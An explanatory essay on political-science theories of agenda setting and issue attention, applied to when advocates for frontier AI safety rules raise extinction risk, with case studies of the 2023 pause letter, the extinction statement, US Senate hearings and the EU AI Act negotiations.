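# Timing and strategic silence in advocacy for frontier AI safety rules

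## How issues reach lawmakers, how attention fades, and what strategic silence means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want binding safety rules for the companies that build these models, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release or to report serious accidents to a regulator. Many of them believe AI could cause mass casualties, escape human control or drive humanity extinct. The catastrophic-risk argument is that these dangers are a reason for such rules.

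Advocates who believe the argument still have to decide when to use it. A lawmaker who accepts it has about as strong a reason to act as he can have, but one who finds it absurd may stop listening to the rest of the case, including parts he would otherwise have accepted. Some advocates therefore argue for the same rules on other grounds, which others think is a mistake.

Political scientists developed most of the ideas that bear on this choice in work on pollution, public housing and company takeovers, long before anyone proposed a law on AI. Those ideas apply reasonably well to AI, with some gaps.

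### Problems, proposals and politics

The standard account of how an issue gains government attention is the American political scientist John Kingdon's, published in 1984. He described three largely independent streams in a political system, which Signé (2026) summarises in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix, often after an accident or a run of complaints. In the policy stream, specialists draft and criticise proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood.

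A new law becomes a realistic possibility when problems, policies and politics come together. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress that it is often brief. Using the window takes policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people inside or outside government who have a favoured proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to.

Some policy windows open on known dates, such as when an election brings in new people, a budget has to pass, or a law comes up for a review that its own text requires. Advocates can plan for these openings years in advance. Others open without notice, after a disaster, a scandal or a public alarm such as the September 2026 warnings from AI company staff.

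Kingdon's followers stress having a proposal ready because some policy windows open suddenly. An AI safety law has to specify which models it covers, which agency enforces it and the penalties for violations. Drafters need months to settle these details and more months to learn which clauses industry will fight. Advocates who start after the window opens spend it drafting. Meanwhile, a legislator who wants to be seen acting will use whatever text is already available, which may be another group's proposal.

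Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, treats this as a core assumption of the framework and objects that it neglects situations where officials are deeply unsure of the facts. The objection has some force for AI, since a bill shelved for two years may regulate a kind of model that nobody builds any more. Still, it is easier to update old definitions in a fortnight than to write a whole bill in that time.

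Not every disaster opens a policy window. According to Signé, Thomas Birkland found in 1998 that the effect depends on whether the public already cared about the field, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. An AI accident might change nothing if its cause is unclear and no coalition is prepared.

After an issue reaches the agenda, lawmakers still have to pass a bill. In 2015, Nicole Herweg and colleagues divided Kingdon's window into two. In the agenda window, advocates join a problem to a proposal. In the decision window, somebody has to find the votes, and party numbers and veto powers matter much more. The catastrophic-risk argument can work differently in each window. A warning of extinction might win a committee hearing but fail to persuade the wavering members whose votes decide the bill.

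The one direct finding on AI comes from Schiff's 2024 study of social media and the US Congress, which Signé describes. It found that public attention to AI led lawmakers' attention when people discussed AI's economic side, but not when they discussed its ethical side. Extinction fits neither category neatly, and the study measured lawmakers' attention rather than their votes.

### How attention fades

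Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, set out what he called the issue-attention cycle. In his view the public rarely stays focused on any domestic problem for long, even a serious one, and its interest passes through five stages:

1. **Before the problem.** Conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only experts and a few interest groups are alarmed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Some dramatic event wakes the public up. People are frightened, and also confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
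3. **Realising the cost.** It dawns on people that a solution would be expensive, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them.
4. **Decline.** Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of mind, and some are simply bored. Usually another issue is just then entering its own second stage.
5. **After the problem.** The issue lives on in what Downs called a "twilight realm" of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

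Downs thought that only some problems go through the issue-attention cycle, most likely those that hurt a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack any lasting power to excite. Catastrophic AI risk matches this list only in part. The first condition fits badly, since a true catastrophe would hurt the majority too. The second holds because many people and companies benefit from AI. The third is less clear, since the subject excites people now but may lose their interest if the danger stays hypothetical.

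Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones drew a less gloomy conclusion from the same pattern. In their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, they argued that a short wave of enthusiasm can create agencies, budgets and laws that keep working after public attention moves on. On their account, most policy fields stay still for long periods because a small circle of officials and interests, which they called a policy monopoly, controls how people understand the issue and who gets a say. A burst of attention can break up a policy monopoly or create a new one. Baumgartner and Jones (2000) later described American policy as a changing mosaic, with some fields running smoothly out of public view while others are openly fought over.

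The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Downs wrote that institutions founded at the peak "almost always persist", and that problems which have been through the cycle keep a higher average level of attention than problems the public has not yet discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency of President Johnson's War on Poverty. Congress replaced it in 1975 with a successor that closed in 1981, though several of its programmes continued elsewhere.

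*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on the whole US federal government, using 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Where the data allowed a comparison, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it. Peters and Hogwood also compared the peaks with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve areas, the peak fell in the decade of greatest public concern, and in four more it came one decade later.

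That partly supports Baumgartner and Jones. But a count of reorganisations doesn't show whether the new bodies had any real power. Decades are also far too coarse a unit for someone with a bill in committee, who needs to know whether anyone will still care in a few months.

Salience, the attention an issue gets relative to others, can collapse while people's opinions stay the same. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* found this pattern in a decade of American polling. People had largely stopped naming pollution among the country's biggest problems, but they still supported environmental protection. So a poll in which most voters favour AI rules is weak evidence that any of them will notice how their representative votes.

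### A race between attention and a bill

If laws outlast attention, the practical question is whether a bill can pass before the attention has gone. A toy calculation makes the stakes clearer. All its numbers are invented. Suppose attention peaks at a level A0 and then halves every h weeks, so that after t weeks it stands at

A(t) = A0 × 2^(−t/h)

If attention halves every 4 weeks (h = 4 weeks), a bill that needs 26 weeks to reach its final vote will have about 1% of peak attention left by then (2^(−6.5)), compared with 25% for a bill that needs only 8 weeks. A team might need about 18 weeks, the difference between the two, to draft a text and consult on it. Under these assumptions, every four weeks of work done in advance doubles the attention left at the vote.

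The formula also shows why advocates might hold an argument back. If they could set off one fresh burst of attention, as large as the first, under 2% of it would remain at the vote if they used it in week 2 of the 26-week bill, compared with half if they waited until week 22.

The result is very sensitive to the half-life h. If h were 13 weeks, the slow bill would also keep 25%. The result is just as sensitive to what the formula leaves out. Downs's fifth stage implies that attention settles at some low level and stays there. If that level is 10% of the peak and only the rest decays, the slow bill arrives with about 11%, ten times the earlier figure. New events can restart the whole process. A frightened public may also make the legislature hurry, which would shorten the 26 weeks.

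More seriously, the formula treats attention as support, but some of the people who start paying attention will be opponents. And a bill that already has the votes might pass with 1% of peak attention, or none.

### Widening a fight or keeping it quiet

E. E. Schattschneider took up the question of whether a bill needs attention at all in his 1957 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, and then in a well-known book, *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960). In the address, he asks his audience to picture a conflict between Tom and Dick. If Harry joins in, the conflict changes, whatever Harry does. Anyone who can keep Harry out can therefore often fix the result beforehand, because the balance of forces is known when there are few enough participants. The side that is winning in private wants to keep the matter private, while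 the losing side has every reason to call for help and appeal to a public authority.

Widening a conflict is risky because conflicts compete with each other. Schattschneider thought the greatest danger to any conflict was a bigger one that captured the public's attention and loyalty. Advocates who widen a fight over AI safety may find that the newcomers want to fight about jobs or China instead.

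Half a century later, Pepper Culpepper (2010) studied the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan and concluded in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He called the politics of low-salience issues quiet politics. When few voters are watching, officials defer to expertise, companies have most of the experts, and a politician faces no penalty for agreeing with them. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that the public can attend to only a few issues at once, so groups with less money win mainly where they can draw news coverage.

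Business can still win when an issue gets public attention, though. The same article describes a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax in which business associations, unusually united, persuaded the press and then the public that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms. Other groups can also benefit from quiet. Danish trade unions do very well out of back-room deals where they are strong and well connected.

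Schattschneider and Culpepper both advise a group with no allies in the legislature to seek public attention. They disagree about a group that is ahead. Suppose safety advocates have quietly lined up a majority for a bill that the AI industry dislikes. By Schattschneider's reasoning, they should now keep others out of the fight. By Culpepper's, the lack of public attention favours their opponents, because the companies will go on lobbying in private and no voters will be watching to punish a legislator who changes sides in the last week. Which of them is right depends on how firm the majority is.

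Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues (2008) offer some evidence in *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates*. They conducted more than 300 interviews on 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington between 1999 and 2002, sorted the people involved into 214 "sides", and followed up to see what each side got. They called sides that wanted to keep existing policy defenders and those that wanted to change it challengers. Advocates of new AI rules are nearly always challengers. The researchers ranked the issues by coverage in Congress and the media, then compared the top third with the bottom third.

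| Result after two years | Low-salience issues | High-salience issues |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders who fully achieved their goals | 75.0% | 62.1% |
| Challengers who fully achieved their goals | 14.3% | 23.6% |
| Challengers with full or partial success | 25.7% | 27.2% |

The first two rows seem to support Schattschneider, but the third removes most of that support. If we include partial victories, challengers did about as well on quiet issues as on prominent ones. The groups are also small. Challengers won outright in 5 of 35 cases on quiet issues and 13 of 55 on prominent ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. Hojnacki and colleagues also warn that attention and conflict increase each other, so an issue may become prominent because change was already coming.

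The findings about defenders of existing policy are perhaps more useful. On issues that drew little attention, defenders mostly needed only to raise doubts. On prominent issues, they contacted more members of Congress and worked harder to make a positive case for existing policy. An advocate who draws more attention to an issue should therefore expect more active opposition.

Widening a dispute can mean bringing in more organised groups or drawing more public attention. Hanegraaff, Berkhout and Wonka, in *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'*, found that these had opposite effects in the European Union. More public attention reduced the tilt towards business among the participants, while more groups increased it, because Brussels has far more business lobbies than campaign groups available to join in. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, in *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, found that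 business does worse than citizen groups overall, but can protect its interests where conflict among groups is low or the European Parliament has a restricted role. Kastner, in *Business lobbying under salience*, found that the financial industry also fared poorly in the debate over an EU tax on financial transactions while the public was watching.

Together, these findings support a rough rule that silence is more useful when a bill already has the votes to pass. In a hypothetical committee of 20, a bill needs 11 votes. If 12 members already support it, a louder campaign can't improve the result, while two defections would defeat the bill. Silence should help in this case, provided the 12 will hold under private lobbying and the later stages (the full chamber, a president's or governor's signature) look equally safe. If only 6 members support it, the bill will fail if advocates stay silent.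 A louder campaign might win the other five votes, and if it drives a supporter away, the bill would have failed anyway.

The second half of the rule needs a qualification, because losing loudly does little harm only if advocates have nothing to protect for the next attempt. A bill that fails this year often returns the next, and a noisy defeat can leave behind organised opponents or a party that has made opposition part of its identity.

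### Silence, reframing, delay and deception

Schattschneider and Culpepper wrote about how much attention an issue should get. The dilemma over whether to mention extinction is narrower, because it concerns one argument. Advocates can campaign loudly about chatbots and children without ever mentioning extinction. Under Culpepper's finding, that public attention would be a reason to expect weaker business influence, even though the advocates are keeping quiet about what worries them most.

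Strategic silence means withholding an argument, for a time or from a particular audience, because an advocate believes it but expects that making it would harm her aim. A campaigner who doesn't mention extinction because she thinks it unlikely is not being strategically silent, since she is leaving out an argument she doesn't believe. Nor is someone who leaves out an argument only because a meeting ran out of time.

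An advocate who believes AI could cause human extinction might visit a senator to support a bill on testing AI models. If she talks about cyberattacks on hospitals, which also worry her, and leaves out extinction, she is combining silence with reframing, which means supporting the same rule with a different argument. The two often occur together, but not always. If she mentioned hospitals first and extinction second, she would be reframing the bill without being silent about anything.

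Now suppose she asks the senator to hold the bill until after the election. This is delay, which postpones the rule itself, and she could ask for it while fully explaining her fears.

If an advocate thinks AI could wipe out humanity but tells a senator who asks that she doesn't, she is deceiving him about her views, even if she does it to help the bill. If she replies that she would rather talk about hospitals, she probably isn't deceiving him, though he may draw his own conclusion.

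Signé describes a less clear-cut tactic, which Johannesson and Qvist call sequential attention. Advocates introduce a reform in small pieces so that decision-makers commit to each one before they can see the full extent of the change. Advocates who ask for a modest reporting rule because it is worth having are doing nothing unusual, but they deceive lawmakers if they promise that they will seek nothing further while planning a licensing regime.

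One worry about silence is that it keeps a subject taboo. People usually express this through the Overton window, the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without looking too extreme to win office. It differs from Kingdon's window, which is a period of time. The idea is named after Joseph Overton, who worked at the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan. He thought that politicians mostly stay inside the range and that outsiders move it by arguing in public for policies outside it. Advocates who win a mild AI law by never mentioning extinction may later find that a stronger one sounds as outlandish as ever.

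The point is fair, but the Overton window is closer to a metaphor than a theory. Advocates can't use it to calculate how much talk shifts the range of acceptable policies, or to predict whether talk will shift it the wrong way, and they can always claim after a defeat that the window has moved.

### What counts as a backfire

Speaking backfires when it makes a binding rule less likely or weaker than it would have been if advocates had stayed silent. Judging this means comparing two versions of the same campaign, only one of which happens.

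Claims that talking about extinction backfired are easy to make but hard to prove, because a bill's passage or failure doesn't show how the talk changed its chances. Suppose a hypothetical bill has a 20% chance of passing if its supporters keep quiet about extinction and a 30% chance if they speak. They speak, and the bill fails, as it would 70% of the time. Commentators blame the speeches, even though they raised the bill's chances by half. If the chances were instead 60% with silence and 45% with speech, and the bill passed after its supporters spoke, nobody would notice that speaking had been a mistake.

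A bill's failure is poor evidence that someone said the wrong thing about it, because attempts to change policy usually fail. In the Washington study by Hojnacki and colleagues, 71% of challengers had achieved none of their goals after two years.

It is hard to judge the effect of blunt speech from a single case for other reasons too. Advocates choose when to speak, and they may speak most bluntly when a bill is already in trouble, which would make blunt speech look harmful even if it had no effect. Other events in the same month could also explain the outcome. Legislators who vote no give reasons, but a member who was always going to side with the industry may dismiss the warnings as science fiction because it is a convenient excuse. Speaking may also lower the odds of a law while strengthening the version that would pass.

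A record from the time showing that a wavering member left because of the argument is better evidence than an opponent's remark afterwards. So is a clause that negotiators cut days after a speech, if their papers connect the two. Similar bills in different states allow a rough comparison when their sponsors made different arguments. Experiments that randomly assign people to hear about extinction or not come closest to showing what would have happened without the argument. But they usually measure what a voter or legislator says after reading a paragraph, and a lot happens between that and a vote.

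## The 2023 open letter and extinction statement

Few politicians had thought much about the catastrophic-risk argument before the spring of 2023. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and a stronger model, GPT-4, followed in mid-March. By the end of May, AI researchers and executives had issued three prominent public warnings. The first made a detailed demand, the second came with a famous scientist's resignation, and the third was a single sentence that didn't ask for any law.

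### The three warnings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute and its co-signatories called on every AI lab to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the main developers. If the labs didn't agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They proposed that labs and outside experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would then audit.

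The letter also contains a longer list of measures for policymakers, including dedicated regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. Its reasons include propaganda, job losses and "loss of control of our civilization", but it doesn't use the word extinction. When Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000.

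On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, confirmed that he had left Google. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), though he added that the company had acted very responsibly. He no longer thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, and he believed scientists should not scale the technology up further until they knew whether they could control it. But he had not signed the pause letter, and he did not tie his warning to any bill. His earlier reticence wasn't strategic silence in the sense used here, since he seems to have held back out of concern for Google rather than to help a law pass.

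The third warning came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Its statement said that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

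DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the statement's short preamble, which explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion". The organisers wanted to end this silence by making extinction a respectable topic.

The extinction statement was so brief that a chief executive could sign it without agreeing to do anything, which probably helps explain why so many did. But it gave a senator who was convinced by it no legislative text to introduce. In Kingdon's terms, the statement presented a problem without a proposal. The pause letter presented both, though the Senate soon showed little interest in its main proposal.

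### The pause and extinction in the Senate

On 16 May a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Late in the session Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked whether the people calling for a pause were right. The transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), shows that almost nobody defended them.

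Altman said that the letter had the wrong frame and that what mattered was audits and safety standards. He wasn't sure what the labs would do after a six-month pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, warned that America's adversaries would not wait, and his colleague Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he took it "spiritually, not literally" and had signed to call attention to the problem. He agreed with Booker that a pause was unrealistic.

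The main demand failed, but that doesn't mean the letter backfired. At the same hearing, Altman and Marcus both endorsed a new federal agency, and Altman agreed that it should license powerful models. Lindsey Graham, a conservative Republican, was impatient with IBM for resisting the idea. The call for a pause may have made licensing look moderate by comparison. The letter may also have made no difference, since nobody at the hearing connected it to licensing.

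The senators gave their own reasons for being there. Hawley said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Several others said they had failed to regulate social media and did not want to repeat that failure. Both motives would have existed without any open letter.

The tone of the Senate Judiciary Committee's AI hearings changed between May and July 2023. In May, Blumenthal called the loss of jobs perhaps his biggest nightmare, and Altman observed near the end that the discussion had mostly concerned current risks. The 25 July session was the committee's fifth on AI that year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). The committee's second *Oversight of A.I.* volume (2024) records that Blumenthal opened it by talking about AI out of control and "potentially even human extinction",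 which he said many experts had raised. He wanted an agency that would research countermeasures as well as write rules.

The extinction statement came out between the two hearings, and all three of the July witnesses (Amodei, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell) had signed it. That makes some influence likely, but Blumenthal did not name the statement in his opening remarks. He credited the witnesses' written testimony and the fears he kept hearing from people in Connecticut and elsewhere. A different set of witnesses might have changed his emphasis even if the extinction statement had not been published.

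### Brussels, Washington and Bletchley

The best documentary evidence of the pause letter's influence is an April 2023 reply from twelve members of the European Parliament (2023), including the two who led its work on the EU's AI Act. They disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its core message, that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules within the AI Act specifically for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. They also asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit.

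Fox News described the reply as coming almost directly in response to the pause letter. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the reply's two lead signatories, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal", the DP Tribune reported. The twelve members also pointed to the sudden public access to powerful AI, and the EU's member governments had already written general-purpose AI into their version of the law in December 2022. The pause letter seems to have hastened or hardened an existing plan, whose fate was decided in the negotiations of late 2023.

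The extinction statement just as clearly influenced von der Leyen's State of the Union address of 13 September. She read the sentence aloud to the European Parliament, then urged a quick agreement on the AI Act and proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the UN's climate panel. The statement's influence on the law itself is harder to find, because the Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

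The US administration's new research plan, which called for work on existential risk, came out on 23 May, a week before the statement. The statement therefore could not have contributed to the plan, though the pause letter and Hinton's resignation could have. The Center for AI Safety nevertheless saw an effect of the statement. In its newsletter the following week, it pointed to the real contrast between the plan and the White House press secretary's laughter at the idea of extinction a few months earlier.

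Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report to the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and share the results of their safety tests. It listed evasion of human control among the dangers of such models. These rules resemble the tracking of powerful systems that the Future of Life Institute had requested in March, but the order mentions neither the letter nor the statement. In the best-known inside account, Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, described other influences. He told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself, heard cloned voices, and, at Camp David, watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI.

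The case that the statement influenced policy is stronger in Britain. On 30 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shared the extinction statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Eight days later he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, which met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. He had already discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, so the statement did not introduce him to the idea. Still, he quoted it in full in a speech on 26 October.

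In that speech Sunak also said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test models, with companies cooperating voluntarily. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed a non-binding declaration that recognised a potential for "catastrophic" harm. Sunak was about as prominent a speaker as advocates of binding rules could want, but he could quote the extinction statement and still draw the opposite conclusion about law, because the statement did not commit him to any rule.

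### Attention in the press and in parliaments

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues studied the debate in Sweden in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024). They searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to 25 October 2023, found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were actually about it. Three readers divided these among themselves and judged whether each piece's central argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term one (hypothetical or existential) or no risk.

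| Central argument | Opinion pieces |
|---|---|
| Short-term risk | 31 |
| Long-term risk | 11 |
| No risk | 32 |

The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, about two months before the pause letter, and rose most steeply for short-term risks. This timing suggests ChatGPT had already started the debate. One piece on long-term risks, published on 18 February, accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

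None of the eleven pieces on long-term risk were by politicians or academic computer scientists, though computer scientists wrote more pieces overall than any other discipline. A single mathematician wrote four of them. The sample is small and covers only Swedish opinion pages, but it suggests that not everyone was discussing extinction by autumn 2023. Leaders were quoting the warning on international stages, while Swedish politicians, at least in print, did not discuss it.

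Less evidence is available for the Swedish parliament. The researcher Malmborg reviewed its debates on AI from 2016 to 2022 and found little disagreement between the parties, according to AlphaGalileo's *Hardly any politicians ask critical questions about artificial intelligence*. He thinks that Nordic governments copied most of their AI policy from the EU. His review ends before the 2023 warnings, so it cannot show whether they led to more disagreement.

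The newspaper search also ends seven months after the pause letter, too early to show when attention stopped rising. Lawmakers remained interested at least until 12 September, almost six months after the letter. The Senate held two hearings on AI that day, one day before the Majority Leader's first "AI Insight Forum", as Miller (2023) noted in *Transcript*. Almost six months is a long time for an issue to stay on the agenda, though new events kept reviving it and some of them had nothing to do with extinction.

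The extinction statement stayed in use after the news coverage faded because pollsters adopted it. YouGov put the exact wording to 1,001 American voters in July 2023, and a student association put it to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used it again with 89 people who attended an event at Harvard, of whom 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards. Attendees at such an event are hardly typical, and agreeing with the statement doesn't show that people are paying attention to it.

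### Too early, or a gift to the companies

In June 2023 some people who shared the fear of extinction began to worry that the warnings had been too successful too soon. If AI capable of killing everyone was still twenty years away, then by 2028 the public would have seen many benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 would look silly, and politicians who had staked their reputations on it would feel foolish. Nobody would want to hear about the danger again, just as it was approaching. People with this worry didn't necessarily think it had been wrong to speak. They wanted campaigners to admit openly that nobody knew the date, and to stay on good terms with researchers who studied present harms, since those researchers might look prescient in five years.

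One reply was that institutions take years to build, so a warning delayed until the danger is certain comes too late to be useful. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made this case in the press release, pointing out that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Others doubted that the warning would ever prove embarrassing. They expected AI to keep astonishing people even if catastrophe was decades away, so few would look back on 2023 as a false alarm. The sceptics answered that people relax when products astonish them without harming anybody.

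The evidence up to December 2026 favors those who were optimistic about credibility. AI has improved very quickly since 2023, and people still take the subject seriously. But 2028 hasn't arrived, and the worry was always about what would happen if progress was slow or harmless. Progress hasn't gone that way, so the campaigners' credibility hasn't faced that test, and the advice to be candid about dates is as sound as it was.

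The other objection, which predates the pause letter, was that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. In February 2023, Moa Johansson, one of the researchers behind the Swedish newspaper study, co-wrote an opinion piece whose headline translates roughly as "Scare talk about AI hides the real problems". The pause letter's first footnote cited a well-known paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues as evidence of AI's risks. All four promptly rejected the letter and, according to Bruinsma and colleagues, wanted attention on concrete short-term risks instead.

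Some critics added that the companies benefited from the fear, because describing a product as powerful enough to end the world also advertises it, and a licensing system might keep competitors out. Marcus raised the concern about competition at the May hearing, warning of rules that look strict but burden only "the little players". Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate. Altman answered that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, with room left for start-ups and open-source projects. That would protect a small firm only until it tried to catch up with OpenAI.

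The Center for AI Safety replied to the charge of distraction by endorsing some of its critics' proposals. One, from the AI Now Institute, was to make developers legally liable for harms their systems caused, whether the harm was a copyright violation or a chemical weapon. Aguirre (2023), in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, similarly asked Congress on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for rules to address discrimination and disinformation as well as existential risks. A later experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, described in AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, found that people who read apocalyptic warnings stayed worried about present harms.

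The Senate transcripts give the distraction charge little support. In May the senators asked about elections, songwriters' copyright, local newspapers and children. By July the chairman was raising extinction in his opening remarks, but Hawley still named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that stories of extinction narrow the policies governments consider towards centralised control. They base this on one manifesto from each of three camps, so their evidence covers what campaigners recommend, not what governments did. They also think that some critics of AI narrow the range of policies too, by treating the harms as too entrenched for reform.

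### What remained by 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. An executive order rests on one president's signature, so a later president can revoke it. The revocation also ended the reporting duty for the largest models.

The British institute survived, which fits Baumgartner and Jones's argument that bodies founded during a burst of attention tend to outlast it. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This gives some support to the critics who feared that present harms would be neglected, since ministers kept the gravest risks in the remit and dropped bias, one of those critics' main concerns. But security and relations with Washington probably mattered more to ministers than the 2023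 statement did.

The summits continued under other names. At the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He talked about opportunity and the damage that heavy regulation could do to a new industry, and did not object that the predictions of 2023 had failed.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went beyond its earlier proposal for a six-month pause and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 134,000 people signed, about four times as many as had backed the pause. In September 2026 staff at AI companies set off new public alarm.

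Congress has passed no binding law on the safety of frontier AI, although Senator Richard Blumenthal promised in September 2023 that "there will be regulation" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). Talk of extinction is a doubtful explanation for the failure, because Congress had done no better with the same companies on social media, when the arguments were about privacy, addiction and children. Senator Hawley complained in July 2023 that senators had talked a great deal about Big Tech but made "absolutely zero movement" towards putting serious legislation on the floor.

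## The EU AI Act negotiations of 2023

In April 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament answered the pause letter by promising to write rules for foundation models into the EU's AI Act, and in June they did. Five months later the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to remove those rules, and for a few days the whole law looked likely to fail. It survived, with binding safety duties for the most capable models. Few fights over frontier AI have ended with such duties, so what people who feared a catastrophe said during the negotiations is worth knowing.

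### How a trilogue works

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, must approve the same text. They negotiate that text in closed meetings called trilogues. For the AI Act, Parliament sent the two members in charge of the bill, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency until the end of 2023, spoke for the governments. The Commission officially acts as a neutral mediator and often drafts the compromises.

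The Council needs a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the population between them, so the other 24 countries can't reach 65%. Under the treaties, though, it takes at least four countries to block a law, so the three would need any one other country to join them. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), a news report of 21 November, the three countries' opposition meant that statutory rules for foundation models could not be expected to win a qualified majority.

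Public opinion has little influence on such a negotiation from week to week, because voters can't see who conceded what. These are close to the conditions of Culpepper's quiet politics. The negotiators have also heard the general case for the law many times. An argument helps if it is tied to a specific clause, or if it gives a reluctant minister something to repeat to companies at home.

Negotiators also trade one issue for another. The AI Act talks had three large open disputes, over foundation models, police use of biometric surveillance, and enforcement. Tudorache told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the three were "interlinked". Negotiators could therefore reject a good argument about foundation models as part of a trade over facial recognition.

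The negotiators also faced a deadline. Belgium would take over the Council presidency in January 2024, and Parliament faced elections that June. If the talks failed, IAPP (2023) expected a delay of at least a year, with a new Parliament and Hungary holding the Council presidency. The deadline favoured the French and German governments because they minded failure less. They could point to start-ups that would be happy without the law, while Parliament's negotiators had spent two years on it.

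### From intended use to foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk, but a model with no specific purpose fell mostly outside the scheme. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace how later texts treated such models.

| Date | Text | What it meant for developers of general models |
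|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific provisions |
| Late 2021 | Slovenian presidency draft | Duties only once someone sells or uses the model for a regulated purpose |
| 2022 | French and Czech presidency drafts | Some high-risk duties, later all of them, if the model might serve a high-risk use |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for every foundation model, whatever its use |
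| 5 November 2023 | Spanish presidency draft | Transparency for all; registration, audits and systemic-risk assessment for the most powerful |
| 18 November 2023 | French, German and Italian paper | A code of conduct, with no sanctions at first |
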